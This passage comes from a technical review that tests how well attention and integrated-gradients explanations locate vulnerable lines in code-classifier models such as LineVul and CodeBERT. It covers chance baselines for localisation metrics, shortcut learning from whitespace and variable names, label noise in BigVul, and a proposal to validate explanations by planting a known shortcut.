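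Cheng and colleagues applied GNNExplainer to IVDetect on programs from SARD, a collection of mostly artificial test cases. Fidelity was between 74% and 92%, but coverage of the triggering lines was between 7% and 64%. Some of the low coverage may be unavoidable, because they used lists of one to seven items, and a list with one item can't cover several triggering lines. Even so, high fidelity didn't guarantee good coverage.

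The study includes neither IG nor any transformer, so it provides no evidence on whether attention or IG is more faithful. It shows only that a method can do well on faithfulness or localisation without doing well on both.

The same study also shows why deletion tests need a random control. On real functions from BigVul, randomly chosen statements did well when the test kept only those statements, but poorly when it removed them. Fidelity also varied greatly between datasets. Removing the seven tokens that LIME ranked highest lowered the probability predicted by SySeVR, a detector built on a recurrent network, by 0.86 on SARD and 0.22 on BigVul. Removing random tokens lowered it by 0.13 and 0.01. A fidelity of 0.22 could therefore be good on one dataset and poor on another.

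Ganz and colleagues tested attention on LineVul by removing the ten highest-scoring lines and measuring how far the classifier's performance fell. They also directed a fuzzer, a program that generates inputs to make software crash, towards the highlighted lines. When it caused a crash, they checked how many of those lines the software had executed beforehand and how close the lines were to the crash. They did this for known flaws in three open-source libraries.

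The deletion test often disagreed with the measure based on which lines run before a crash. In the libxml2 example, removing the two lines that SmoothGrad marked made the graph-based classifier ReVeal stop flagging the function, but removing line 26, which GNNExplainer marked, did not, although that line requests the memory block that is too small. Across the libraries, GNNExplainer did worse than SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM in the deletion test on ReVeal, but 15.5% of the lines it marked ran before a crash, the highest share of any method. The share for random lines was 8.2%.

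Deletion is a suitable test of whether an explanation shows what the classifier uses, although Ganz and colleagues conclude that it is a poor way to judge explanations. They give the example of a model that recognises boats by the water around them. Removing the water would change the prediction, so an explanation that highlighted the water would do well in the test without showing the boat. This is a good objection if the aim is to find a bug, but an explanation meant to show what the classifier uses should highlight the water.

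In the deletion test, LineVul's attention did about as well as Grad-CAM on ReVeal and better than the other explanations. It did less well with the fuzzer, where the program executed 10.0% of its lines before a crash, only slightly more than for random lines, although those lines were closer to the crash. LineVul's training uses only function labels, which rules out the reason Ganz and colleagues suggest. They propose that LineVul trains its explanations on the lines that fixes changed, which would tie them to quirks of the data. A simpler possibility is that attention correctly found the lines that the classifier relied on, and that many of them had little to do with the crash.

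The deletion result is encouraging for attention, but the other explanations in the test were for different classifiers, which may be more or less sensitive to losing ten lines. Comparing attention with IG would require removing each method's top lines from the same functions and running LineVul on both versions.

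## Whether either method finds the vulnerable lines

A localisation test needs line labels, usually BigVul's, whereas a deletion test can run on any function. Pintore and colleagues used BigVul's labels to compare attention, AttnLRP and IG on the same classifiers, with a measure that uses every line's score.

### Detection Alignment

Detection Alignment (DA) first rescales a function's line scores to lie between 0 and 1. It then treats each score as a degree of membership, so that a line with 0.4 belongs 40% to the set of lines the method picked out. Lines labelled vulnerable belong fully to a second set, and all other lines don't belong to it at all. DA is the overlap of the two sets divided by their union:

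$$\text{DA}=\frac{\sum_l \min(r_l,\,g_l)}{\sum_l \max(r_l,\,g_l)}$$

Here $r_l$ is the rescaled score of line $l$, and $g_l$ is 1 if the line is labelled and 0 otherwise. Because no score exceeds 1, the numerator is the total score of the labelled lines, and the denominator is the number of labelled lines plus the total score of all the other lines.

With the invented line scores for `greet`, and a rescaling that maps the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, the calculation is:

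| Line | Line score | Rescaled | Label | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| **Total** | | | | **1.00** | **2.09** |

DA is 1.00 / 2.09, or 0.48. The vulnerable line ranks first, but DA is below one half because the other lines also have positive scores. If the fix had changed line 2 instead, DA would be 0.36 / 2.73, or 0.13.

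DA also depends on how concentrated the scores are, so two methods that rank the lines identically can get different DA values. For example, squaring the rescaled scores leaves the ranking unchanged, but it raises DA from 0.48 to 0.69 if the labelled line is line 3 and lowers it from 0.13 to 0.06 if it is line 2.

Pintore and colleagues average DA over all vulnerable functions in the test set, counting each function the classifier missed as 0. The average therefore depends on both how well the classifier detects vulnerable functions and how well the scores locate the labelled lines.

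### The results

Pintore and colleagues trained CodeBERT, LineVul and CodeT5-Small. The first two start from the same pre-trained CodeBERT network but have separately published training procedures. CodeT5-Small has six encoder layers, which read the code, and six decoder layers, which can generate text. The researchers trained each model separately on BigVul, Devign and PrimeVul for ten epochs, or passes through the training data, and kept the version with the best F1 on validation data. They then tested all nine classifiers on BigVul's 18,864 test functions. The paper gives the number of vulnerable functions as 1,005 in one place and 1,055 in another. The second figure matches Al Debeyan and colleagues' count for the same split.

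For each classifier they computed DA with attention from the first encoder layer, attention from the last encoder layer, AttnLRP and IG:

| Training set | Model | F1 | First-layer attention | Last-layer attention | AttnLRP | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| BigVul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| BigVul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
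| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
| PrimeVul | CodeBERT | 0.17 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |
| PrimeVul | CodeT5 | 0.29 | 0.0045 | 0.0046 | 0.0107 | 0.0062 |

They left out LineVul trained on PrimeVul because its F1 was below 0.01.

Whether attention beats IG depends largely on which layer the attention comes from. First-layer attention beats IG on all three BigVul-trained classifiers, by 0.010 on CodeBERT, 0.025 on LineVul and 0.045 on CodeT5. IG beats it on CodeT5 trained on Devign, but only by 0.138 to 0.134, and the table has no margins of error. IG beats last-layer attention on CodeBERT trained on BigVul and on all three Devign-trained models, nearly matches it on LineVul trained on BigVul, and clearly loses to it only on CodeT5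 trained on BigVul.

Pintore and colleagues suggest that the first layer does better because it captures more meaningful patterns. This is possible, but first-layer weights can't reflect context. The first layer could also do better because it favours long lines, or lines that contain certain function names. Ranking lines by token count would have tested the line-length explanation, but the paper doesn't include this test.

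AttnLRP and IG, which both trace the model's output back to its input, give similar results. Their DA differs by at most 0.011 on the six classifiers trained on BigVul or Devign.

Pintore and colleagues conclude that non-vulnerable lines drive most of the classifiers' correct predictions. All the DA values are indeed far below 1, but a value of 0.12 is hard to interpret without knowing what DA an uninformative score would get.

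### The chance level

Suppose every line of a function has the same score $c$, and a share $p$ of the lines is labelled. Substituting these into the formula gives

$$\text{DA}=\frac{cp}{p+c(1-p)}$$

With $c=1$ this is simply $p$, so a function with BigVul's median share of labelled lines, 7%, gets 0.07. Random scores with an average of $c$ give about the same result in a long function. The last column of this table shows what happens if the labelled lines all score 1 and the other lines average 0.4, close to the average in the `greet` example:

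| Share of lines labelled | All lines score 1 | All lines score 0.4 | Labelled lines score 1, others 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.060 |
| 7% | 0.070 | 0.063 | 0.158 |
| 20% | 0.200 | 0.154 | 0.385 |

In a typical function, DA could reach only about 0.16 even if the scores ranked every labelled line at the top. A DA of 0.12 is therefore much less bad than it looks on a scale from 0 to 1.

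LineVul's DA when trained on BigVul may also be no better than chance. The three shares in the table are BigVul's quartiles, and the functions with the largest shares of labelled lines raise the average considerably. If every line scores 0.4, the quartiles alone put the average DA between 0.06 and 0.16. LineVul misses roughly one vulnerable function in eight, which lowers this range to about 0.05 to 0.14. All four of its values, from 0.085 to 0.121, fall within that range.

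The range is wide, and the true chance level is lower because some functions always score 0, either because they have no labelled line or because all their labelled lines lie beyond the 510-token limit. First-layer attention could therefore be better than chance. Shuffling the line scores within each function and recomputing DA would show whether it is, and this would take little work because the classifiers and scores already exist.

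The Devign-trained classifiers give another reason to doubt that these values reflect much knowledge of vulnerabilities. Their DA is about as high as that of classifiers with an F1 above 0.9, but their own F1 is only 0.10 to 0.13. About 5.6% of the test functions are vulnerable, so flagging every function would give an F1 of 0.11. If the Devign-trained models flagged most functions, their averages would include few zeros, which together with chance overlap could explain their DA.

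The function `path_name`, which Pintore and colleagues use to illustrate misalignment, may be another case of chance overlap. Its labelled `strcpy` line has a rescaled first-layer score of 0.354, and the union of the two sets is 8.392, which gives a DA of 0.042. The scores of the other lines add up to 7.392. If the function has 23 lines, those lines average 0.336, and giving every line that score would produce a DA of 0.040. The labelled line would then have scored close to the average of the others, although some of them, such as the `memcpy` call, scored much higher.

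Their other example, `arm_dma_alloc`, is a vulnerable function that the classifier missed. They attribute its DA of 0 to the high score of line 8, when the labelled line is line 4. But they also give the union as 1, and it would be at least 2 if line 8 had a score of 1. DA counts all line scores in a missed function as zero, which fits a union of 1. The DA of 0 therefore comes from that rule and doesn't show where the attention went.

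Scoring missed functions as zero makes it hard to compare classifiers. A classifier with an F1 of 0.40 could find anywhere from 25% to 100% of the vulnerable functions. If the BigVul-trained CodeBERT found only 40% of them, its first-layer DA on the functions it found would average 0.31, well above LineVul's. Comparing methods on one classifier avoids this problem because every method gets zeros for the same functions.

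### The PrimeVul rows

Missed functions can't explain the lowest values in the table. An F1 of 0.17 requires a recall of at least 9.3%, the figure for a classifier with perfect precision (no false alarms). CodeBERT trained on PrimeVul must therefore have found at least 98 of the 1,055 vulnerable functions. If those 98 scored at the chance level of 0.07 and all the others scored zero, the average DA would be about 0.0065.

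The reported value for first-layer attention is 150 times lower, at 0.0000433. Multiplying it by 1,055 gives a total of 0.046 for the whole test set. That is roughly the DA of `path_name` alone, so the other 97 or more functions would have to contribute almost nothing. This could happen if nearly all of them had no labelled lines within the token limit, but it seems unlikely. More plausibly, the F1 and the DA come from different test data or different versions of the model.

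The CodeT5 row is less extreme. Its F1 of 0.29 requires a recall of at least 17%, so chance overlap would give about 0.012. AttnLRP is close to this at 0.0107, while the other scores are between 0.0045 and 0.0062. The journal version repeats the preprint's values and states that both F1 and DA come from the BigVul test set, but it doesn't address the mismatch. Until someone reruns the released code, these two rows are best left out of any comparison between attention and IG.

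### Dangerous statements and buggy paths

The low overlap may be due to BigVul's labels, since a fix often leaves the exploitable statement unchanged. *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?* avoids this problem by using two other targets. The first is potentially vulnerable statements, which a program finds by their form: memory allocation and release, string functions such as `strcpy`, array and pointer access, and arithmetic. In `greet`, lines 3 and 4 both qualify, because the list includes `puts`. Such statements are also common in safe code, so they are only places where a careful reader would start looking for a bug.

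The study covered CodeBERT, LineVul, CodeT5 and UniXcoder, another pre-trained code model, each fine-tuned on four datasets. If the target contains $k$ tokens, the overlap measure selects the $k$ highest-scoring tokens and divides the number that are also in the target by the number in either set. An overlap of 20% therefore means one third of the selected tokens are correct, and an overlap of 50% means two thirds are.

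For gradient-type scores, the study averaged the results of four tools: Saliency, gradient times input, DeepLift and SHAP. IG was not among them. For attention, it looked at each head separately and chose the tokens at either end of the strongest links, which differs from summing the attention a token receives. These were the typical overlaps:

| Scores | Potentially vulnerable statements | Buggy paths |
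|---|---|---|
| Four gradient-type and SHAP tools, averaged | 10–20% | 5% or less |
| Attention, all heads | 10–20% | below 7% |
| Attention, best single heads | up to 40% on BigVul, 50% on D2A | not given |

Attention and the other tools did about equally well, so this comparison gives no reason to prefer one over another. The best heads did much better, but picking the highest-scoring of 144 heads after seeing the results will always turn up some that look good. A fair test would choose the heads on one set of functions and measure their overlap with the vulnerable lines on another set.

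Chance could again explain the overlap, and the study doesn't report the chance level. If the target makes up a share $q$ of a function's tokens, randomly chosen tokens give an overlap of about $q/(2-q)$. For a quarter of the tokens this is 14%, in the middle of the range that the study found. A share of this size is plausible because vulnerable functions in BigVul contain an average of 146 potentially vulnerable elements.

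The buggy paths come from D2A, a dataset built with Infer, a program that analyses C code without running it. Each path is a sequence of statements that leads to the error, such as an allocation followed by a write past its end. D2A's labels are also based on Infer's reports, so a classifier trained on D2A could be expected to learn these paths. Even so, neither attention nor the other tools had a typical overlap above 7%. Based on their own experiments, Cheng and colleagues similarly suspect that explanations mainly pick up differences between vulnerable and normal samples, and that the detectors don't learn how a vulnerability is triggered.

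In the same study, copying the potentially vulnerable statements to the start of each function before training improved F1 in 11 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. It also raised the average overlap for attention by 51% to 232%, although overlap with the buggy paths fell. Part of the increase may be automatic, because the copied tokens count as part of the target, which raises the target's share of the input and therefore the overlap expected by chance.

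### Why 65% and 0.12 can both be right

LineVul's attention had a Top-10 Accuracy of 65% and a first-layer DA of 0.12 on the same dataset. Both figures can be right because Top-10 Accuracy requires only one labelled line in the top ten, and functions that the classifier missed lower DA but not Top-10 Accuracy.

For example, a function might have 100 lines, seven of them labelled. One labelled line scores 0.8, and fewer than ten lines score higher. The other six labelled lines score 0.3, and the unlabelled lines average 0.4. The function is a full success under Top-10 Accuracy, but its DA is 2.6 / 44.2, or 0.06, slightly less than it would be if every line scored 0.4.

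Random rankings also do surprisingly well on Top-10 Accuracy. When 7% of the lines are labelled, the probability that ten random lines include at least one of them is about

$$1-(1-0.07)^{10}=0.52$$

A random ranking has a 22% chance of placing at least one vulnerable line in its top ten when 2.5% of the lines are labelled vulnerable, and an 89% chance when 20% are. Given the quartiles of this share in BigVul, a random ranking would average between 41% and 66%, and probably near 55% if shares are spread fairly evenly between the quartiles. LineVul's 65% is therefore probably better than chance, but by much less than it seems, and LIG's 53% on the same test may be no better than chance.

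Attention's twelve-point lead over LIG still holds, because both methods ranked the same functions, but LIG may have been doing little better than guessing.

Al Debeyan and colleagues found 62% with LIG, but their figure counts labelled lines with a positive score, whatever their rank, so it isn't comparable with LineVul's 65%.

### Detectors built to name the lines

Attention and IG have to find vulnerable lines using a classifier that never saw a line label. A detector can instead learn the lines directly, as Kalouptsoglou, Siavvas and colleagues, in *LocVul* (2026), propose. Their system works in three steps:

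1. A fine-tuned CodeBERT classifier decides whether a function is vulnerable.
2. If it is, a separate CodeT5 model with 223 million parameters writes out the vulnerable lines. It learned to do this from BigVul functions paired with their labelled lines.
3. The model sometimes writes a line that isn't in the function. The system then replaces it with the most similar real line, which it finds by comparing embeddings.

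The remaining lines follow in their original order, which produces a full ranking. Kalouptsoglou and colleagues compared this with their own version of LineVul's attention scores on BigVul and averaged the results over ten runs:

| Measure | LocVul | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Top-10 Accuracy | 82.8% | 71.4% |
| Share of a function's labelled lines in the top ten | 79.0% | 57.7% |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the first labelled line | 79.4% | 43.6% |
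| Median false alarms before the first labelled line | 0 | 2 |
| Effort for 20% recall | 0.57% | 0.61% |
| Recall within 1% of lines | 29.8% | 28.6% |

The biggest gain is at the top of the list. LocVul can only reach these values for mean reciprocal rank and Top-10 Accuracy if its first line is correct in at least 76% of the functions. Its generated lines match the labelled ones exactly in about 60% of the functions. The gains on the last two measures are small, probably because both depend heavily on how the classifier ranks whole functions.

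Attention also does better here than in the original LineVul experiments. Kalouptsoglou and colleagues attribute this mainly to excluding vulnerable functions that have no line labels, on which no method can succeed. That could explain the rise of 6.4 points in Top-10 Accuracy, but not the mean reciprocal rank of 43.6%. LineVul's published results for the top one, three, five and ten lines imply a mean reciprocal rank of at most 27%. The two versions of the attention scores must differ in some other way, perhaps in the layers they use or in how they treat comments and blank lines.

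LocVul leads because it was trained on line labels, which ordinary explanation methods don't need, and tested on the same dataset. BigVul also contains duplicate functions, and a random split can place copies in both the training and the test data. The comparison shows that a model can learn to reproduce BigVul's labels much better than attention does, but not how well it would do on new projects. LocVul's lines also don't explain the classifier, because the model that generates them works independently of it.

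Wang, Liu and colleagues, in *ANVIL* (2026), tested several line-level detectors on unfamiliar projects. ANVIL itself needs no vulnerability labels for training. It hides one line at a time and asks CodeLlama-13B, an open language model for code, to fill the gap using the surrounding code. The more the original line departs from what the model expects, the higher its score. The idea is that most published code is correct, so a line with a mistake should look unusual. The final score adds up four parts:

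- the model's average error in predicting the original line
- whether its own line matches the original exactly
- how its confidence in the first token compares with a typical value for vulnerable code
- the number of nodes in the line's syntax tree, a measure of complexity.

The test used 273 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul, all from projects that don't appear in BigVul or Devign. LineVD and LLMAO are detectors that learn from line labels. Both of them, like LineVul, had trained on BigVul:

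| Method | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANVIL | 11.7% | 31.3% | 41.4% | 61.8% |
| LLMAO | 9.2% | 17.3% | 26.2% | 51.8% |
| LineVD | 9.2% | 15.4% | 23.1% | 49.6% |
| LineVul (attention) | 4.0% | 17.0% | 30.0% | 49.6% |

ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable line scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 50% is chance. It compares lines across functions, which attention scores aren't designed for. The first three columns compare lines within one function, so they are a fairer test.

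Truncation gives LineVul an advantage in those columns because it left only about 25 lines per function to rank, while the other detectors ranked an average of 141. Wang and colleagues report that 455 labelled lines remained after truncation, or roughly 7% of the lines LineVul ranked. If these were spread evenly over the functions, random ranking would score about 7% Top-1, 19% Top-3 and 29% Top-5 accuracy. Attention's results are almost the same or worse. ANVIL had to rank the full functions, where random ranking would score only about 3%, 8% and 13%, so its lead over attention is larger than it appears in the table. All these chance levels are approximate because labelled lines tend to cluster.

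LineVD and LLMAO also did poorly, although they were trained on line labels. Both placed vulnerable lines in the top five for fewer functions than attention did. Training a detector on line labels therefore doesn't guarantee good localisation on new projects, and LocVul's large margin on BigVul may also shrink there.

ANVIL did slightly better on 147 vulnerable functions whose flaws became public after CodeLlama's training data ended, with a Top-5 accuracy of 47.3%. Training on the published fixes can't explain that result. However, ANVIL takes about one second per line on a high-end graphics processor, while LocVul takes about a fifth of a second for a whole function.

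Wang and colleagues tested each part of ANVIL's score separately on Magma, a collection of real bugs, each with an input that triggers it. One part, the number of syntax-tree nodes in a line, uses no language model and had an ROC-AUC of 55.6% on its own. Complicated lines, which are usually also long, are therefore somewhat more likely to be vulnerable, so any method that favours them has an advantage.

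## Whether the explanation or the classifier is at fault

When a method highlights a line labeled harmless, the classifier may have relied on that line, the scores may misrepresent what the classifier did, or the label may be wrong and the line may be part of the bug. Comparing scores with labels can't distinguish these causes, but changing the code and rerunning the classifier often can.

### Editing code without changing its meaning

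Suppose a classifier gives `greet` a probability of 0.95, and an explanation method ranks line 4, `puts(buf);`, highest. A programmer could replace that line with `printf("%s\n", buf);`, which prints the same text. A second edit could repair only line 3. Unlike a deletion test, both edits leave a complete, working function.

| Edit | If the probability falls | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|
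| Reword the highlighted line | The classifier relied on its wording | The method misreported the classifier, or other lines supply the same evidence |
| Repair the bug | The classifier responds to the bug, or to something else the repair changed | The verdict doesn't depend on the bug |

Neither edit checks the label. For that, someone has to read the code or find an input that triggers the flaw.

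The choice of edit matters, as Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, found when they renamed variables. Random new names barely affected CodeBERT. They then took names that were common in training functions of the opposite class, so a vulnerable function received names typical of safe ones. One function with a memory leak went from a probability of 0.95 to 0.23 when `s`, `nbits` and `inverse` became `out1`, `dst0` and `out0`. They also inserted calls typical of the opposite class in places that the program never executes. These are CodeBERT's F1 scores:

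| Test code | Devign | BigVul |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Random variable names | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Five most common names from the opposite class | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Random unexecuted code | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Unexecuted calls from the opposite class | 0.52 | 0.10 |

A tester who had tried only random names would have concluded that names do not affect CodeBERT's predictions. The random insertions also serve as a control for truncation, because any added code can push later lines past the token limit. They barely lowered the score, so truncation is unlikely to explain the fall to 0.10, provided the two kinds of insertion were similar in length.

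### A matrix in the PHP source code

*Broken Promises* (Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) opens with a bug in the source code of PHP, a language for web programming. A function takes a value from a table and converts it to a number without checking its type, an error called type confusion. LineVul correctly flagged the function, but its attention scores pointed to an earlier, unrelated line that declares a 3 × 3 matrix and fills it with zeros.

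The tokens with the most attention on that line were `float`, `{{` and `}}`. They occurred together in 198 vulnerable training functions and 67 safe ones, so 75% of the functions containing all three were vulnerable, compared with about 7% of the whole dataset by Imgrund and colleagues' count. Vulnerable functions tend to be longer, so any combination of tokens is more common in them, but length seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. Copies of a few functions could have inflated the count.

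Imgrund and colleagues then rewrote the code in a different style, and LineVul classed it as safe although the bug was still there. The classification therefore depended on something harmless, but not necessarily on the matrix, because the rewrite also moved a line break in the `if` condition and changed how the numbers were written. The zeros became `0o0`, a notation that no C standard up to C23 accepts, so such tokens must have been rare in training. Rewriting only the matrix line, in ordinary C, would have tested the attention scores better.

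Their larger experiment shows how much LineVul depended on layout in general. They reformatted BigVul's test functions with an automatic tool and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of vulnerable functions caught and the share of safe functions cleared. Guessing gives 50%. They also retrained LineVul on formatted code and on tokenised code, in which single spaces separate the tokens and all line breaks are gone. ReVeal, the graph-based classifier, is included for comparison:

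| Test code | LineVul | LineVul, formatted training code | LineVul, tokenised training code | ReVeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 83.6% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| Google style | 59.0% | 68.4% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| Mozilla style | 57.7% | 67.6% | 65.3% | 63.6% |
| Formatted, variables renamed, comments removed | 50.4% | 55.8% | 60.3% | 62.3% |

The abstract gives losses of up to 30%, but the Mozilla style alone costs LineVul 35 percentage points. To summarise the damage, Imgrund and colleagues average the accuracy over the variants, giving more weight to those that a language model finds more plausible as code. They call the relative change the confounding effect:

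$$c=\frac{\sum_a M_a\,P(a)-M}{M}$$

Here $M$ is the accuracy on the original code, $M_a$ is the accuracy on variant $a$, and $P(a)$ is the variant's weight. LineVul's weighted average accuracy across the variants is 58.7%, so $c$ is −37%. For the version trained on tokenised code, $c$ is close to zero.

Oddly, the version trained on formatted code does much better on code in its original layout than on formatted code. The original layout may still contain some clue that formatting removes, or the training conditions may differ from the description. Independent evidence still supports the main finding. On functions from Chromium and Debian, LineVul's balanced accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing, while the version trained on formatted code reached 64%.

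### Repairing the bug

*Are We Learning the Right Features?* (Das, Fabiha and colleagues, 2025) tested how a classifier's verdict responds when the flaw itself is edited. Its tool, VIPer, looks for ten kinds of flaw in SARD, the collection of mostly artificial programs, and edits each one in two ways. For example, suppose a program reserves 10 bytes and copies 40 into them. The verdict should stay the same if the program is edited to reserve 9 bytes, which preserves the flaw, but change if it is edited to reserve 40, which removes it.

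LineVul, trained on SARD, kept the same prediction after every edit, whether the edit preserved the flaw or removed it. The other four detectors changed their predictions somewhat more often when a flaw was removed, but averaged over all five detectors, about 84% of these repairs left the prediction unchanged.

For these programs, a method that ranked the overflowing copy first would score perfectly on localisation, even though repairing that line doesn't change LineVul's prediction. The ranking could still be faithful if several parts of the function are each enough to produce the prediction, as the two dangerous calls are in the tiny classifier, because repairing only one would then leave the label unchanged. Das and colleagues counted changes of label, so they could have missed smaller effects on the probabilities.

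Renaming gives a better idea of what LineVul did use. When Das and colleagues replaced the programs' own names with neutral ones, LineVul's precision fell by 67.7 percentage points and its recall by only 0.4. It still caught the vulnerable functions but now flagged many safe ones too, so the original names had apparently served as signs of safety. Reformatting the code lowered each measure by less than half a point, but on BigVul it severely hurt performance. The same architecture learned different shortcuts from different data, so a shortcut found on one dataset is weak evidence about a classifier trained on another.

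*Explainability-based Debugging of Machine Learning for Vulnerability Discovery* (Sotgiu, Pintor and Biggio, 2022) combined explanations across the Devign dataset to look for shortcuts, and found that spurious correlations consistently influenced CodeBERT's decisions. Combining explanations removes the oddities of individual functions, but not a bias that the explanation method has on every function, such as scoring punctuation too highly. The patterns are therefore good candidates for an editing test.

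Pintore and colleagues suspect that the `memcpy` call in `path_name` misleads a CodeBERT model trained on Devign. Replacing the call with a loop that copies the same bytes, then rerunning the classifier, would test this directly. Similarly, deleting only the comments would test whether LineVul relies on the comment lines that LIG credited.

### Does LineVul read the indentation?

In Pintore and colleagues' experiments on BigVul, LineVul had an F1 score of 0.91 and CodeBERT had 0.40, although both start from the same pre-trained network. Differences in training could explain part of this gap, but whitespace is a more likely explanation for most of it.

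There is fairly direct evidence that LineVul's predictions depend on whitespace. *Multitask-based Evaluation of Open-Source LLM on Software Vulnerability* (2024) obtained an F1 of only 0.272 for LineVul, against the published 0.91. Removing blank lines and comments changed little, but trimming the spaces at the beginnings and ends of lines lowered the score drastically. *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?* joined all tokens with single spaces before training, to give every model the same input. Trained this way, LineVul had an F1 of 0.39 on BigVul, CodeBERT 0.41 and CodeT5 0.40. Imgrund and colleagues' reformatting changed the indentation without removing it, which was enough to severely degrade the original LineVul's performance.

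The explanation for CodeBERT's score in Pintore and colleagues' table is an inference. They used the version from CodeXGLUE, Microsoft's collection of benchmarks for code models. *Line-level Semantic Structure Learning for Code Vulnerability Detection* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites CodeXGLUE's code as an example of preprocessing that strips line breaks and indentation. If Pintore and colleagues kept that step, their CodeBERT received code without its layout, and its F1 of 0.40 is what one would expect from the other results.

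Two details need checking in their released code. The first is whether their CodeT5 received the layout, which this account requires because the model had an F1 of 0.93. The second is how tokens were matched to lines for any classifier whose input had no line breaks, since line scores can't be computed without some record of which token belongs to which line.

Wang and colleagues regard layout as useful information. When they kept it, CodeBERT's accuracy on Devign rose from 63% to 65% and UniXcoder's rose from 64.8% to 68.8%. Line breaks and indentation show where statements end and which belong together, so gains of this size could be legitimate. A rise in F1 from about 0.4 to 0.91 is harder to defend this way, especially when switching from one tidy formatting style to another eliminates it.

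It is unclear why indentation predicts BigVul's labels. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that projects differ in style and in their share of vulnerable functions. However, most functions in BigVul are safe, so recognising the project probably wouldn't be enough to reach 93% balanced accuracy. The programs that extracted the functions may have handled spacing differently in vulnerable and safe ones, but this is a guess.

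A classifier given stripped code does far worse, even though removing runs of spaces frees up tokens and lets more of a long function fit within the 510-token limit.

If LineVul relies on whitespace, faithful token scores should be high on the tokens for line breaks and indentation. Suppose IG attributes a rise of 0.93 in the probability of "vulnerable", 0.65 of it to whitespace. A tool that drops whitespace tokens ranks the lines by the remaining 0.28, a minor part of the explanation. A tool that keeps them adds the 0.65 to the lines that contain the whitespace, and may rank a deeply indented closing brace first. In both cases the developer may see a harmless line at the top, with no indication that the layout was responsible.

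Reporting the total score of the whitespace tokens separately would solve this. With IG, that total is a share of the change in output, because of completeness. With attention, it would be a share of the attention received, which could be large just because there are many whitespace tokens. Reformatting the function and running the classifier again is a simpler check and doesn't depend on either method.

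### Missing code and wrong labels

The token limit causes some failures regardless of the quality of the scores. It truncated 426 of the 1,055 vulnerable functions in the BigVul test set. If every labelled line in those 426 functions lay beyond the cut, even a perfect method could find a labelled line in only 60% of the 1,055. The true ceiling is higher because some of those lines come before the cut.

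If a function's whole flaw lies beyond the point where the input is truncated and the classifier still labels the function "vulnerable", it must have relied on something else. Researchers don't need an attribution method to establish this, and any line such a method highlights is harmless because the flaw was not in the input. They could count such functions with the existing data.

Wrong labels are more common than truncated functions. *DiverseVul* (2023), which introduced another dataset of vulnerable functions, distinguishes three kinds of error:

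- The vulnerability spreads over several functions, so none of them contains all of it.
- The function is safe, but the fix had to change it, for example to pass an extra parameter.
- The function is safe and has no connection with the vulnerability. The programmer merely changed its spacing or some unrelated feature in the same commit.

One study found that between 17.4% and 50% of the functions labelled vulnerable in the four datasets it examined were irrelevant to the flaw. It estimated that "vulnerable" labels were 60% accurate in its own dataset, 24 percentage points above the figure for BigVul and two similar collections combined. *LineVD* removes functions in which the fix made only cosmetic changes. This handles the easiest cases but leaves in functions where the fix made unrelated changes to the code.

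These errors also make a high F1 weaker evidence that a classifier detects vulnerabilities. Ding and colleagues estimated that only 25% of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels are correct, and LineVul found 86% of the functions with that label. By that estimate, at most 29% (25/86) of the functions it found were correctly labeled, even if it found every truly vulnerable one. The other 71% or more were wrongly labeled. Some of them contain part of a larger flaw, but the rest have no vulnerable line to find, so the classifier can have matched their labels only by luck or a shortcut.

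Line labels can also be misleading, even when the function label is right, because a fix often changes a different line from the one an attacker would exploit. For this reason, Ganz and colleagues treat the crash site and the patch as separate locations.

### What overlap with the labels can prove

Even with perfect labels, overlap alone doesn't identify the cause of a mismatch:

| | The classifier uses the bug | The classifier uses something else |
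|---|---|---|
| **High overlap** | The scores may be faithful | The scores are misleading, or the bug and the shortcut share a line |
| **Low overlap** | The scores are misleading | The scores may be faithful |

Attention beat LIG by 65% to 53% in Top-10 Accuracy, but the classifier seems to have relied heavily on indentation, so we wouldn't expect a faithful method to rank the labelled lines first. Attention's higher score therefore doesn't show that it tracks the classifier better, and may even count slightly against it. The lower score doesn't show that LIG is more faithful either. LIG could have missed the bug because it correctly reported a shortcut or because of a poor baseline, and the published scores are compatible with both.

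Pintore and colleagues blame the classifiers for the low Detection Alignment they measured. The editing experiments suggest they are largely right, but their own measurements couldn't establish this, because unfaithful scores would also have produced low values. Cheng and colleagues are more cautious about the detectors they studied, and attribute poor localisation both to explainers that select the wrong features and to detectors that learn irrelevant patterns.

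### Planting a shortcut

To judge the methods, researchers need a classifier whose reasons they already know. They can build one by planting a shortcut:

1. Take a cleaned dataset and give all functions the same formatting, which removes the known shortcut.
2. Choose a harmless line, such as a declaration of an unused variable, and insert it at a random position in half of the functions. Label those functions "vulnerable" and the others "safe", whatever their original labels.
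3. Insert a decoy of the same length and form, with a different variable name, in half of each group. The decoy then has no relation to the label.
4. Train the classifier, then confirm by editing that adding the planted line to a new function turns the verdict to "vulnerable" and removing it turns the verdict back. Adding or removing the decoy should have no effect.
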